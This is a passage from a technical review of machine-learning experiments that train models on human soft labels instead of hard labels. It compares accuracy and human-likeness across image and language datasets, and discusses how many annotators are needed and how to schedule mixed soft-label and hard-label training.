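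| LeNet | Machine-made labels | 88.0% | 56.3% |
| LeNet | Human soft labels | 59.4% | 65.1% |

Training on human labels instead of machine-made ones lowered the simplest network's score by 26 points when measured against the machine-made labels, but raised it by 6 points when measured against the human majority. Neither score shows which network is better at reading digits, because each set of reference labels comes from the same source as one network's training labels. No writer produced these images, so a blend halfway between two digits may have no correct answer.

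On images that everyone labeled the same way, LeNet trained on human soft labels agreed with the human label 96.5% of the time but with the machine-made label only 80.2% of the time. The two sets of labels must therefore differ on at least 16% of these images. When everyone sees a 4 and the classifier's preferred label is a 9, the classifier's label is probably wrong. If a model appears to do worse after training on human labels, researchers should therefore check the reference labels before blaming the training.

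### Accurate networks that are not human-like

Training on human labels usually improved both accuracy and human-likeness in these experiments, but a more accurate model is not always more human-like. *Same Target, Different Basins* found that mixup was 1.4 points more accurate than soft labels, yet its entropy correlation was only 0.25, compared with 0.39 for soft labels and 0.29 for the majority vote. This was despite mixup matching the annotators better than the majority vote did on cross-entropy. Mixup spread its probability in a way that reduced the average loss, but it was not especially uncertain about the photographs that people disagreed on.

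This difference between two training methods does not prove that more human-like networks must be less accurate. Mixup can blend soft labels as easily as hard ones, but the comparison did not include that combination. Based on these results, a user who cares only about the top answer would choose mixup, while one who needs probabilities that reflect human disagreement would choose soft labels.

More advanced designs were not reliably more human-like either. Shake-Shake was the most advanced of Peterson and colleagues' eight networks, but before fine-tuning on human labels it was not among the three that best matched people. Averaging the predictions of all eight lowered cross-entropy against human labels to 0.41, which was lower than any single network trained only on hard labels achieved, but still well above the 0.28 that PyramidNet reached after fine-tuning on human labels.

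Singh and Pakrashi tested more recent hard-label training on CIFAR-10H and on FER+, a dataset of faces that up to ten people had sorted into eight expressions. For each task, they fine-tuned eight networks pretrained on other images. The correlation between a single network's uncertainty and human disagreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.55. On 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H test photographs, all eight networks gave the same answer although the workers had disagreed. The researchers call such cases a critical failure because the networks' agreement hides an ambiguity that people would notice.

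That judgement seems too harsh for CIFAR-10H. A photograph counts as disputed if even one of about 51 workers disagrees with the rest, and the estimate above shows how easily occasional slips could cause that. The workers also gave about six times as many answers as the networks, so they had many more chances to disagree. If one worker clicks on deer for a photograph of a horse, eight networks that confidently answer horse are right, and they would have to learn to reproduce the slip to match the annotator distribution.

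The criticism is more persuasive for FER+. Eight networks agreed on 33.5% of its test images when the raters did not, and a face can reasonably look both sad and neutral. The two networks that scored 93.0% and 95.1% on CIFAR-10H matched the raters' majority on only 77.9% and 78.7% of FER+ images. But if six raters chose "sad" and four chose "neutral", a network that answers "neutral" gets no credit for that image, even though four of the ten raters gave the same answer.

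## Effects measured in language tasks where people disagree

The image experiments could check models against labels that did not come from the annotators. Most language datasets with several judgements per item have no such labels. Their correct answers are decided by a vote among the same people who supply the soft labels, so they cannot show when the majority is wrong. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects to the assumption that every item has one true answer, because people's labels can also differ when a question is subjective or has several plausible answers.

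### One hundred judgements per sentence pair

Much of the recent evidence comes from ChaosNLI, a natural language inference dataset that Nie, Zhou and Bansal published in 2020. It has labels from 100 people for each of 1,514 sentence pairs from SNLI and 1,599 from MultiNLI, a similar dataset. That is about 17 times as many pairs as Lalor, Wu and Yu had for SLMG.

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* fine-tuned language models on 2,179 of these pairs and tested them on 467 others. The main model, DeBERTa, had already learned the task from three larger hard-labelled datasets. The study divided the test pairs into thirds by how much people disagreed about them. The table gives the KL divergence for each third (lower is more human-like).

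| Training labels | Least disagreement | Middle third | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality labels | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Label smoothing, 30% | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Label smoothing, 50% | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Soft labels | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

After training on plurality labels, the model's predictions were almost twice as far from people's judgments on the pairs that divided people most. Heavy label smoothing fixed this, but only by making the model less confident on every pair. With three classes, 50% smoothing turns every entailment label into (0.667, 0.167, 0.167). This roughly matches the balloon pair's entailment share but puts far too much probability on contradiction, and it is badly wrong for a pair on which everyone agrees.

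Singh and colleagues also used ChaosNLI, but with a much weaker model. They left a text-embedding model from OpenAI unchanged and trained only a small two-layer network on its output. The next table compares their results with those for DeBERTa and RoBERTa, another language model. The two studies used different test pairs, so only comparisons within the same model are exact.

| Model | Training labels | Accuracy against the plurality label | KL divergence | Entropy correlation |
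|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed embeddings | Plurality | 51.8% | 0.367 | 0.130 |
| Fixed embeddings | Soft | 55.3% | 0.319 | 0.284 |
| RoBERTa | Plurality | 74.7% | 0.356 | 0.353 |
| RoBERTa | Soft | 78.4% | 0.145 | 0.615 |
| DeBERTa | Plurality | 76.9% | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| DeBERTa | Soft | 77.8% | 0.136 | 0.643 |

All three models became more human-like. Accuracy rose by 3.5 to 4 points for the two weaker models but by only 0.9 points for DeBERTa, a difference of about four test pairs that was not statistically significant. Training on soft labels gave higher accuracy than the best label smoothing in only two of nine combinations of data split and random seed.

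Soft-label training directly lowers KL divergence from the crowd, so some improvement on that measure was expected. Entropy correlation is a fairer test because none of the models was trained on it. DeBERTa's correlation did not exceed 0.489 at any level of smoothing. Soft labels still did better when 80 annotators supplied the training labels and the other 20 supplied the test distributions, with a correlation of 0.577 compared with 0.417 for the best smoothing.

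Neither study could have shown a model to be more accurate than the crowd, because the answer key was the plurality label. The results do bear on one part of the 2017 warning. The subsampling study gives 62%, 25% and 13% as a typical split on such a pair. If that split is representative, a randomly chosen annotator agrees with the plurality about 62% of the time, and RoBERTa and DeBERTa already agreed with it more often than that. Soft labels did not pull them down towards the average annotator, as expected for models that answer with their top class.

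### How many annotators each pair needs

Lalor, Wu and Yu had tried 20 annotators instead of 1,000, but reported only the effect on accuracy. The subsampling study also measured human-likeness. It built soft labels from random samples of ChaosNLI's annotators and retrained DeBERTa on each set. The percentages show how much of the improvement from replacing plurality labels with 100-annotator soft labels each sample achieved.

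| Annotators per pair | KL divergence | Share of improvement | Entropy correlation | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality label only | 0.232 | 0% | 0.482 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 85% | 0.588 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 98% | 0.648 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

KL divergence levels off at about 10 annotators, while entropy correlation needs 20 to 50. According to the study, this is because KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the most popular class, which takes only a few annotators to estimate. Entropy also depends on the smaller shares.

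The balloon pair shows how misleading a small sample can be. The chance that three randomly chosen annotators all give it the same label is

$$0.659^3 + 0.026^3 + 0.316^3 \approx 0.32.$$

Three annotators would therefore all choose the same label about a third of the time, making this ambiguous pair look clear. With ten annotators, the chance is under 2%. Across the dataset, the entropy of three people's labels had a correlation of only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100 labels. The correlation rose to 0.74 with ten people and 0.85 with twenty.

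Correcting the labels can recover some of the missing precision without more annotators. If seven of ten annotators choose entailment and three choose neutral, the raw soft label gives contradiction a probability of zero, which is probably too low. Adding a third of a vote to each class changes the label from (0.7, 0.3, 0) to about (0.67, 0.30, 0.03). With ten annotators, this correction lowered KL divergence from 0.150 to 0.137, close to the 0.136 that the same model reached with all 100 annotators. The improvement in entropy correlation was not statistically significant.

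Very small samples of annotators may also reduce accuracy. In the runs that tested this correction, raw soft labels from three annotators gave 75.5% accuracy, compared with 77.7% for the full 100. Training on plurality labels gave 76.9% on average in the main experiment, but each of those labels was the plurality of 100 votes, and a project with only three annotators would not have that many.

The pattern was similar on DICES-990, a set of 990 items that people had rated as safe or unsafe. Three annotators gave 90% of the improvement in KL divergence and 62% of the improvement in entropy correlation. Its label distributions also come from the crowd, so these scores too measure how closely a model resembles people, not whether its answers are correct.

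These thresholds may be optimistic for a real project. The study always used all 100 annotators' labels to decide when to stop training, even when the training labels came from only three annotators. It also held the number of pairs fixed, so the results do not show whether a project that can afford 10,000 labels should buy ten for each of 1,000 pairs or two for each of 5,000.

### Hate speech, moral sentiment and legal problems

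Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, testing 14 training methods on six datasets. The datasets cover hate speech, offensiveness, misogyny in Arabic, moral sentiment, natural language inference (ChaosNLI), and requests for legal help that practising lawyers sorted into 33 areas of law. The researchers fine-tuned language models of roughly 100 million parameters on every dataset, and the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 on the English ones.

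Two of the simplest methods, soft labels and repeated labelling, did best. Repeated labelling trains on each annotator's answer separately. Each method clearly beat training on the majority vote in 68 of 78 settings, where a setting is one combination of dataset, model and performance measure. The table, calculated from the paper's list of exceptions, separates measures that score a single answer from those that compare whole distributions.

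| Model | Soft labels clearly better, scoring one answer | Soft labels clearly better, comparing distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Small models | 12 of 14 settings | 28 of 28 settings |
| LLaMA | 6 of 12 settings | 22 of 24 settings |

Soft labels made both kinds of model more human-like in almost every case, but clearly improved the larger model's answers in only half. One exception was the highest-scoring model in the study. LLaMA trained on majority votes agreed with the majority on 95% of test posts in a hate-speech dataset about Brexit, and soft labels did not clearly improve on that.

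This fits the 2017 expectation that soft labels help weak models more than strong ones. It does not show that soft labels do harm, because "not clearly better" could mean no change, and a model at 95% has little room to improve. The researchers also tuned the training settings for the small models but used the defaults for LLaMA.

Size alone did not make the models more human-like. After majority-vote training, LLaMA had a lower entropy correlation than the small model on five of the six datasets used to test both, counting the two halves of ChaosNLI separately. On offensiveness, for example, both models were about 81% accurate, but the correlation was 0.38 for the small model and 0.22 for LLaMA.

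LLaMA did better with repeated labelling than with soft labels on ChaosNLI and the Brexit posts, although the two methods have the same objective in expectation. Training for longer on soft labels did not close the gap. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest that large models benefit from being able to fit one answer at a time, but they did not test this. Repeated labelling also takes much more compute, since it makes ChaosNLI's training set 100 times larger.

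The answer key for the six datasets was again the annotators' own vote. For the legal dataset, 18 lawyers also compared outputs from two methods at a time and chose the more accurate one. With LLaMA, soft labels ranked first of 13 methods and majority voting fourth. With the small model, they ranked fifth and eighth. These ranks are rough because each pair of methods received only about eight judgements. The lawyers compared the models only with one another, so the test could not show whether any model was better than a lawyer.

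The lawyers' judgements also cast doubt on the automatic scores. For the small model, the lawyers generally preferred the methods that agreed most with the majority vote (a correlation of 0.79), but for LLaMA the correlation was almost exactly zero.

None of these experiments can show whether learning from human labels reduces a language model's general ability. Kurniawan and colleagues replaced the layer that produces LLaMA's text with one that outputs only the classes, so the model could no longer answer other questions. Singh and colleagues did not change their embedding model.

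### Politeness and rating scales

Singh and colleagues also trained on POPQUORN, a set of 3,700 texts that people sorted into five levels of politeness, with an average of 6.7 annotators per text. Accuracy against the majority label was 52.0% with either kind of training. Training on soft labels lowered KL divergence from 0.430 to 0.361 and raised entropy correlation by 24%. Because politeness is a matter of opinion, the more human-like model is better here.

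In the paper's own results, soft labels reduced KL divergence by about 20% on average across the three datasets, not the 32% it reports. The reductions were 32% for the difficult CIFAR-10H photographs, 16% for POPQUORN and 13% for ChaosNLI.

Many opinion surveys use a rating scale, such as 1 to 5, and researchers often train models on the mean rating. The ratings (1, 1, 3, 5, 5) and (3, 3, 3, 3, 3) both have a mean of 3, although the first group of raters is sharply divided and the second is unanimous. *Reducing Supervision Uncertainty Induces Model Miscalibration*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning site, argues that training on the mean makes models predict the spread of people's ratings poorly. In several subjective tasks, models trained on the full distribution of ratings were better calibrated, and their predictions were at least as good. The paper treats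 such tasks as having no objective answer, so it does not test whether a model can be more accurate than its raters.

An accurate model may not need retraining to produce more human-like probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all of a model's logits by one number, which changes its confidence but not its top class, so top-class accuracy stays the same. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) warn that fitting the temperature to majority labels can make a model look well calibrated in the usual tests while it still underestimates how much annotators disagree. They fit their adjustments to the full annotator distribution instead.

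However, a single temperature cannot help a model identify which items are ambiguous. In the ChaosNLI experiments, temperature scaling lowered the KL divergence of the DeBERTa model trained on plurality labels only slightly, from 0.226 to 0.212, and barely changed its entropy correlation. The temperature was fitted to plurality labels, and one fitted to the human distributions might have lowered KL divergence further. But even the best smoothed model, whose temperature was fitted to the human distributions, reached an entropy correlation of only 0.494.

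### Tests labelled by different people

A model can score well because its test labels reflect the same annotator habits as its training labels. *Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization* (Wright and Augenstein, 2022) reduced this problem by training on one dataset and testing on another whose labels came from a different source. It compared eight ways of making soft labels on four tasks, always with RoBERTa.

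Four of the eight methods start from the annotators' answers. The simplest uses the share of votes for each class. Another applies the softmax function to the vote counts, so a vote of four to one gives (0.95, 0.05) instead of (0.8, 0.2). The other two use statistical models that estimate how reliable each annotator is. The remaining four methods combine the results of the first four.

On textual entailment (tested on SNLI) and on finding causal claims in medical text, models trained only on soft labels did better than models trained on the datasets' own gold labels. Both training sets had fewer than 1,000 examples, and the results varied widely between runs. On part-of-speech tagging (labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on), gold labels alone worked best. That task has fairly settled conventions, which may be why the crowd's uncertainty added little.

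The largest effect was on toxic comments. A model trained on the majority vote scored almost 20 points lower than one trained on the dataset's original annotations. The 0 to 100 scale combines how many toxic comments the model finds with how often it is right. Models trained on soft labels lost much less, especially when the labels accounted for each annotator's reliability. But the training annotators were chosen partly because they identified as African American or LGBTQ, while the test labels came from a general pool. The two groups may have different views about what is toxic, so the gap does not show that the first group made more mistakes.

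No method was best on every task, but the combined labels were the most consistent. Raw vote shares were among the worst soft labels for toxicity.

These tests could expose errors specific to the training crowd, which a vote among the same people cannot do, but not errors that both sets of annotators share. Wright and Augenstein also did not measure how well the training annotators would have done on the test items, so their results do not show whether any model outperformed the training crowd.

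### Models trained to be right

All the training methods discussed so far make models more like people. Training a model to find correct answers might instead make it less able to predict people. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of language model. The first kind was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. The second kind, reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks answers to math or coding problems.

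The models had between 8 billion and 671 billion parameters, and each reasoning model had a counterpart built from the same base model. The smaller reasoning models are distilled versions, which learned by imitating R1's output, so their results are only indirect evidence of the effect of R1's own training.

The researchers tested models on three tasks: detecting hate speech, recognising emotions in GoEmotions comments, and predicting which of two chatbot responses people prefer. They split the emotion task into positive, negative and ambiguous emotions, making five datasets in total. They gave each model the annotation guidelines and asked what percentage of annotators would choose a label. The score is the average gap between the model's estimate and the true share, so 0.2 means the model was off by 20 percentage points on average.

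The table shows averages over the five model sizes. "Direct" and "step by step" both refer to the models trained on human preferences, but only in "step by step" were they instructed to reason before answering. The random items are a sample of 1,000 from each dataset. The divided items are 200 items on which between a third and a half of the annotators disagreed with the majority.

| Dataset | Random: direct | Random: step by step | Random: reasoning model | Divided: direct | Divided: step by step | Divided: reasoning model |
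|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preference | 0.254 | 0.250 | 0.247 | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Hate speech | 0.229 | 0.203 | 0.177 | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Positive emotion | 0.249 | 0.226 | 0.215 | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.265 | 0.246 | 0.242 | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.273 | 0.252 | 0.257 | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

On divided items, the reasoning models beat their counterparts in only 18% of comparisons across prompts with and without worked examples. Ni and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models' training harms the prediction of disagreement. On random items, however, the reasoning models had the smaller gap in 62% of comparisons. Asking the other models to work step by step usually helped them, so reasoning itself does not seem to be the problem.

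A model can do well on divided items without understanding why people disagree, by giving estimates near 50%. By construction, the true share on each of these items lies between a third and two-thirds, so a program that always answered "50%" would never be off by more than 0.167, which is better than every average in the table. The reasoning models may simply give more extreme estimates, which would hurt them on divided items and help them on random ones, where people often agree.

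A small qualitative check suggests a reason for more extreme estimates. Ni and colleagues read the reasoning for 40 items on which DeepSeek-R1 and its counterpart gave different predictions. For 85% of these items, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was mainly about the guidelines, with the assumption that everyone would apply them the same way, while its counterpart's reasoning covered people's different backgrounds.

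Training on human labels still worked better than using a large language model on most of the datasets. DeBERTa was trained on the share of annotators who chose each label. On hate speech, its predictions of how much people would disagree about each item had a correlation of 0.55 with their actual disagreement, compared with 0.46 for the best large language model. DeBERTa also did better on all three emotion datasets, but on chatbot preferences its correlation was close to zero, while the best large language model's was 0.23.

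The study gives only limited support to the idea that being right conflicts with resembling people. Its accuracy measure again scores models against the majority label, so it could not have identified a model that was right where most annotators were wrong. A model can also predict a mistake without sharing it. The chess network Maia-2, for example, could find the best move when imitating strong players and still predict the blunders of weak ones.

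How the researchers questioned the models made more difference than how the models had been trained. They either asked for a percentage or asked ten times for the most likely human answer and counted the replies. Asking for a percentage gave a better estimate of the annotator distribution in more than 90% of comparisons, but a better prediction of the majority label in only 28%. If a system needs both an answer and an estimate of how many people would disagree with it, it may therefore be better to ask for them separately.

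## Combining a small soft-labelled set with a larger hard-labelled one

Lalor and colleagues expected a large hard-labelled set to limit any damage from soft labels, but their experiment could not show whether it did. A short calculation shows that this protection depends on how much weight the soft labels have in training, and that it fails if the hard labels are no better than the crowd's. A final phase of training on soft labels alone can also undo it.

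### How much weight the soft labels can have

Let $h$ be the hard label written as probabilities, with 1 for the named class and 0 for the others, and let $p$ be the soft label. A joint objective gives the soft label a share λ of the loss, called the soft-label weight:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,H(h,q) + \lambda\,H(p,q).$$

Cross-entropy multiplies each target probability by the log of an output and adds the results, so the two terms merge into one:

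$$L = H(t,q), \qquad t = (1-\lambda)\,h + \lambda\,p.$$

If a model sees both labels for the same input, or for inputs it cannot tell apart, it therefore learns their weighted average.

Suppose the hard label is correct and the crowd's favourite answer is wrong. The average gives the correct class $1 - \lambda + \lambda p_{\text{true}}$ and the wrong one $\lambda p_{\text{wrong}}$. The wrong class comes out on top only if

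$$\lambda > \frac{1}{1 + p_{\text{wrong}} - p_{\text{true}}}.$$

In the earlier example, 70% of annotators gave the same wrong answer to the misleading items and 30% were right, so the threshold for those items is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. With λ at 0.5, the target is 0.65 for the correct class and 0.35 for the wrong one, so a model that fits it perfectly still answers correctly. The threshold falls to 0.56 if 90% of annotators make the mistake and the rest are right. It falls to 0.5 if everyone makes it, so when λ is below 0.5, a correct hard label always gives the correct class the highest target probability.

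An ideal model with correct hard labels would thus score 100% in that example if λ were below 0.71 and 90% if it were above. The share of people who make a mistake varies across real items, so accuracy would fall in stages as λ rose from 0.5 to 1.

A model can become fairly human-like before λ reaches the risky range. For the balloon pair, a perfect fit to the averaged target has a KL divergence from the crowd's label distribution of 0.21 when λ is 0.3, 0.09 when it is 0.5 and 0.03 when it is 0.7.

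Knowledge distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, uses an older form of this two-target loss. A small model learns from both the correct labels and a larger model's output probabilities. Lalor and colleagues point out that the larger model learned from a single label per example, so its probabilities reflect its own uncertainty rather than the annotators'.

If every example counts equally, λ is the soft-labelled share of the training set. For SLMG, that is 180 pairs out of about 550,000, or 0.0003. Each of the 180 pairs would have to appear about 7,600 times in every pass through the others for λ to reach 0.71. So few soft labels could hardly help or harm a model if they were shuffled in with the rest. SLMG gives them more influence by training on them separately.

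The overall λ can be misleading, because labels average out among similar inputs and not across the whole dataset. If one kind of item makes up a share $g$ of the hard-labelled set and $s$ of the soft-labelled set, the soft-label weight for that kind is

$$\lambda' = \frac{\lambda s}{\lambda s + (1-\lambda) g}.$$

Suppose λ is 0.5, and misleading items make up 10% of the hard-labelled set but 30% of the soft-labelled one. Soft labels then carry 0.75 of the weight on misleading items, which is high enough for the model to learn the crowd's mistake. This can easily happen when researchers collect soft labels mainly for difficult items. In *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals*, Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues combined 1,000 soft-labelled CIFAR-10 photographs with 9,000 hard-labelled ones, and the 1,000 were more confusing than average.

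Giving a small soft-labelled set a large weight also risks overfitting. One baseline in the 2017 experiment added every worker's answer to the training data as a separate example, about 180,000 in all. In expectation, this is the same as soft-label training with λ at about 0.25. Compared with ordinary training on SNLI, accuracy fell by 1.0 points for the LSTM and 0.6 points for the NSE, and did not change for ESIM. The drops may be because the networks spent a quarter of their training on the same 180 pairs and overfitted them. The crowd's mistakes are a less likely explanation, because a λ of 0.25 is too low for them to outweigh the hard labels.

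### The hard labels must be better than the crowd's

If the hard label is the crowd's plurality label, the hard and soft targets have the same top class, and so does their weighted average at every λ. The hard labels then limit the model to the plurality label's accuracy.

Hard labels are no better if each comes from one randomly chosen annotator, much as most of SNLI's do. Over many similar inputs, these labels average out to the annotator distribution, so changing λ does not change the target.

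A low λ also preserves wrong hard labels. If 80% of annotators give the right answer and 20% agree with a mistaken hard label, the right answer gets more weight than the wrong one only when λ exceeds 0.625. In Pavlovic and colleagues' synthetic digits, the machine-made labels often contradicted unanimous annotators, so a λ below one half would have preserved the machine's mistakes.

Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Black & White*, trained networks on soft labels together with hard labels, which were either the datasets' gold labels or a majority vote of the annotators who had supplied the soft labels. Each network had one output for the hard label and another for the soft label, and the two outputs' losses were added without weighting. The tasks were labelling parts of speech in tweets and judging whether a proposed stem belonged to a word. The table gives accuracy against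 the gold labels, averaged over ten runs. The ranges cover three versions of the soft-label loss.

| Test | Hard labels used | Hard labels only | With soft labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, cross-validation | Gold | 85.7% | 86.6–86.8% |
| Parts of speech, cross-validation | Majority vote | 75.2% | 75.8–76.0% |
| Parts of speech, separate test set | Gold | 85.8% | 85.9–86.3% |
| Parts of speech, separate test set | Majority vote | 77.8% | 78.5–79.2% |
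| Stemming | Gold | 73.6% | 75.3–77.1% |
| Stemming | Majority vote | 71.3% | 73.2–77.5% |

In part-of-speech tagging, the source of the hard labels mattered far more than the soft labels. Replacing gold labels with majority votes lowered performance by 8 to 10.5 points, and adding soft labels to the majority votes recovered about one point. The crowd's labels were evidently much worse than the gold labels, yet adding them to gold-label training did no harm and usually helped slightly.

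Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the 2017 remedy, and its results support the remedy. But Fornaciari and colleagues do not report how accurate the majority vote was, so the gold-trained network may not have been better than the crowd to begin with. The network also had a separate output for each kind of label, so it never had to fit an average of the two. The outputs could affect each other only through shared layers, so the λ threshold does not apply. This design would suit a system that needs both an accurate answer and an estimate of disagreement, though the researchers did not measure how well the second output matched the annotators.

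The stemming gains are less convincing than they look because accuracy rose but F1 fell in five of the six comparisons. F1 is a score that balances missed cases against false alarms.

### Ten labels for a few pairs and one for the rest

Collecting soft labels for some examples usually means labelling fewer examples overall. Zhang, Gong and Choi studied this trade-off in two papers. In the first, *Capturing Label Distribution* (2021), they removed 10,000 single-label pairs from the SNLI or MultiNLI training data and added 1,000 pairs from ChaosNLI with ten labels each. They trained RoBERTa on the single labels and then on the soft ones, and tested it on 500 other ChaosNLI pairs from each source.

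Each test pair had two reference labels, the original from five votes and a newer one from 100 votes. The last column gives an earlier estimate of human accuracy on a different selection of pairs.

| Test pairs | Reference label | Single labels only | Soft-labelled pairs added | Human estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 5 votes | 68.4% | 69.0% | 77.5% |
| SNLI | 100 votes | 71.0% | 74.0% | 94.0% |
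| MultiNLI | 5 votes | 67.0% | 64.6% | 66.0% |
| MultiNLI | 100 votes | 60.4% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

KL divergence fell from 0.55 to 0.20 on SNLI and from 0.80 to 0.18 on MultiNLI. Accuracy rose in the three rows where the model started below the human estimate and fell in the one where it started above. This pattern fits the 2017 argument, but it is weak evidence, because the model started only one point above the human estimate in that last row and its 2.4-point fall amounts to about 12 pairs. The training labels and the 100-vote references also came from the same annotation project, so the model may simply have moved from one crowd's conventions to another's.

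With a smaller budget of 15,000 labels, accuracy on SNLI's five-vote labels fell from 66.8% to 62.4%. The 2017 argument does not explain this drop, because the model was well below the human estimate. Zhang, Gong and Choi suggest that the model had seen too few different examples. If they again used 1,000 pairs with ten labels each, those pairs took up two-thirds of the budget.

The second paper, *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (Zhang, Gong and Choi, 2021), compared ways of combining the two sets. Every version used 150,000 labels, either one each for 150,000 pairs, or one each for 145,000 pairs and ten each for another 500. The table gives the MultiNLI results and the soft-label weight each method implies.

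| Training method | λ | KL divergence | Accuracy, 5 votes | Accuracy, 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single labels only | 0 | 0.572 | 62.8% | 57.8% |
| Both sets shuffled together | 0.003 | 0.370 | 62.6% | 58.4% |
| Soft-labelled pairs repeated to equal the others | about 0.5 | 0.293 | 61.4% | 61.0% |
| Single labels first, then soft labels | 1 in the last phase | 0.216 | 63.8% | 64.6% |

As the weight on soft labels increases, the model becomes more human-like and agrees more often with the 100-vote labels. Its agreement with the five-vote labels hardly changes. The pattern was similar on SNLI, where KL divergence fell from 0.548 to 0.227 and accuracy against the 100-vote labels rose from 67.0% to 72.2%.

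The improvement from shuffling is surprisingly large for a λ of 0.003, and the first paper found no improvement from merging the sets. The two papers also give different KL divergences (0.753 and 0.572) for what seems to be the same MultiNLI baseline, although they give identical accuracies for it. The direction of the results is more reliable than the exact gain from shuffling.

With only 6,000 labels, the researchers used 1,000 single-label pairs and the same 500 soft-labelled ones, so shuffling alone gave a λ of one third. Shuffling, repetition and the final soft phase then performed almost equally well on KL divergence. The order matters most when the soft-labelled set is a tiny fraction of the training data.

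The number of labels per pair in the soft-labelled set made little difference. Accuracy against SNLI's 100-vote labels was about 73% and KL divergence was 0.22 whether the set had 500 pairs with 20 labels each, 1,000 with ten or 5,000 with five. (The listed set sizes add up to between 140,000 and 170,000 labels, not the constant 150,000 stated in the paper.) With only 1,000 labels in total, accuracy was 61.4% with two labels on each of 500 SNLI pairs and 60.2% with one label on each of 1,000 pairs. That is a difference of six test pairs, which is too small to show which approach is better when there are so few labels.

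Training on the soft labels last worked best here. This does not contradict the warning about order, because the single labels were no better than the crowd's, so finishing on soft labels did not override better ones.

### What a final soft-label phase can undo

During a phase on soft labels alone, λ is effectively 1, and the model no longer gets any correction from the hard labels. Each update changes parameters that the model also uses for other inputs, so the model can lose abilities it learned earlier, which is known as forgetting. Both SLMG schedules, including the interspersed one, end on the soft-labelled pairs, although a single pass through 180 pairs involves few updates.

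A short final phase of training on soft labels can have a large effect. In their second paper, Zhang, Gong and Choi trained for 3,500 steps on single labels and then for only 30 on soft labels, at a low learning rate of 0.00001. Those 30 steps, less than 1% of the training, produced the whole difference between the first and last rows of the table above.

They tested this schedule on unfamiliar data by training on 6,000 SNLI labels and evaluating on MultiNLI. The model that finished on soft labels scored 43.2% against the five-vote labels and 32.4% against the 100-vote labels. The second score is about what random guessing among three classes would give. A model trained throughout on mixup blends of both sets scored 49.0% and 48.0%. The test did not include a model trained on single labels alone, so the final soft-label phase may not have caused the poor result.

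*Embracing Ambiguity* (Meissner, Thumwanit and colleagues, 2021) included the missing control by comparing hard and soft labels for the same pairs. The researchers first trained the language model BERT on more than 900,000 hard-labelled pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI, then gave it a final phase of training on a smaller set with either hard or soft labels. One set had 36,200 pairs with five annotators each. Another had 55,517 SNLI pairs, each with a single rating from 0 to 1 of how likely the hypothesis was. The researchers converted each rating into class probabilities, so that 0.1 became 0.8 for contradiction and 0.2 for neutral. The table gives accuracy against ChaosNLI's 100-vote labels.

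| Pairs in the final phase | SNLI: hard labels | SNLI: soft labels | MultiNLI: hard labels | MultiNLI: soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five annotators | 75.0% | 75.5% | 56.6% | 58.1% |
| Likelihood ratings | 58.8% | 59.6% | 52.6% | 51.8% |
| Both sets | 61.6% | 64.2% | 58.2% | 57.7% |

Before the final phase, the model scored 75.0% on SNLI and 55.7% on MultiNLI. The five-annotator labels did not reduce accuracy, but the likelihood ratings lowered it by more than 15 points on SNLI. Hard labels based on the same ratings lowered it just as much, so softness was not the cause. The ratings had changed what the labels meant. For example, someone who thinks a neutral hypothesis is unlikely may rate it 0.1, which the conversion turns into a probable contradiction. Leaving out the most extreme ratings raised SNLI accuracy from 59.6% to 67.9%.

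Earlier training on more than 900,000 hard-labelled pairs did not prevent this loss, because a large set protects a model only while the model is still training on it, and this model had stopped.

The most direct remedy is to intersperse hard-labelled examples in every batch, so that the loss covers abilities the model might otherwise forget. The last row of Meissner and colleagues' table gives some support for this. Adding the five-annotator pairs to the likelihood ratings raised soft-label accuracy from 59.6% to 64.2% on SNLI and from 51.8% to 57.7% on MultiNLI.

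A low learning rate and a small number of steps also limit how far the parameters can move. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation* used a learning rate of 0.00002 and about 680 steps on soft labels (calculated from its batch size). It found no loss of accuracy compared with an equally long phase on plurality labels, but it did not retest the model on its earlier training datasets, where forgetting would be easiest to see.

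Another option is to average the model's parameters from before and after the soft-label phase:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}.$$

Averaging the two models requires no further training, and it is easy to try several values of α. If the phase changed the model little enough, the averaged model's logits lie roughly between those of the two originals. Suppose the correct answer to a two-class item had a probability of 0.9 before the phase and 0.3 after it. Averaging the logits equally gives a probability of about 0.66, so the model is right again, and it stays right until α, the weight on the later model, exceeds about 0.72. After a larger change, the averaged model may behave unlike either original. None of these mixing experiments used averaging, so it needs checking in each case.

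### Choosing a schedule and knowing when to stop

The most useful test items are those from the earlier audit on which the model is right and the plurality wrong ($b$) or the reverse ($c$). These items should stay out of training, along with a random sample of items on which the model and the plurality agree.

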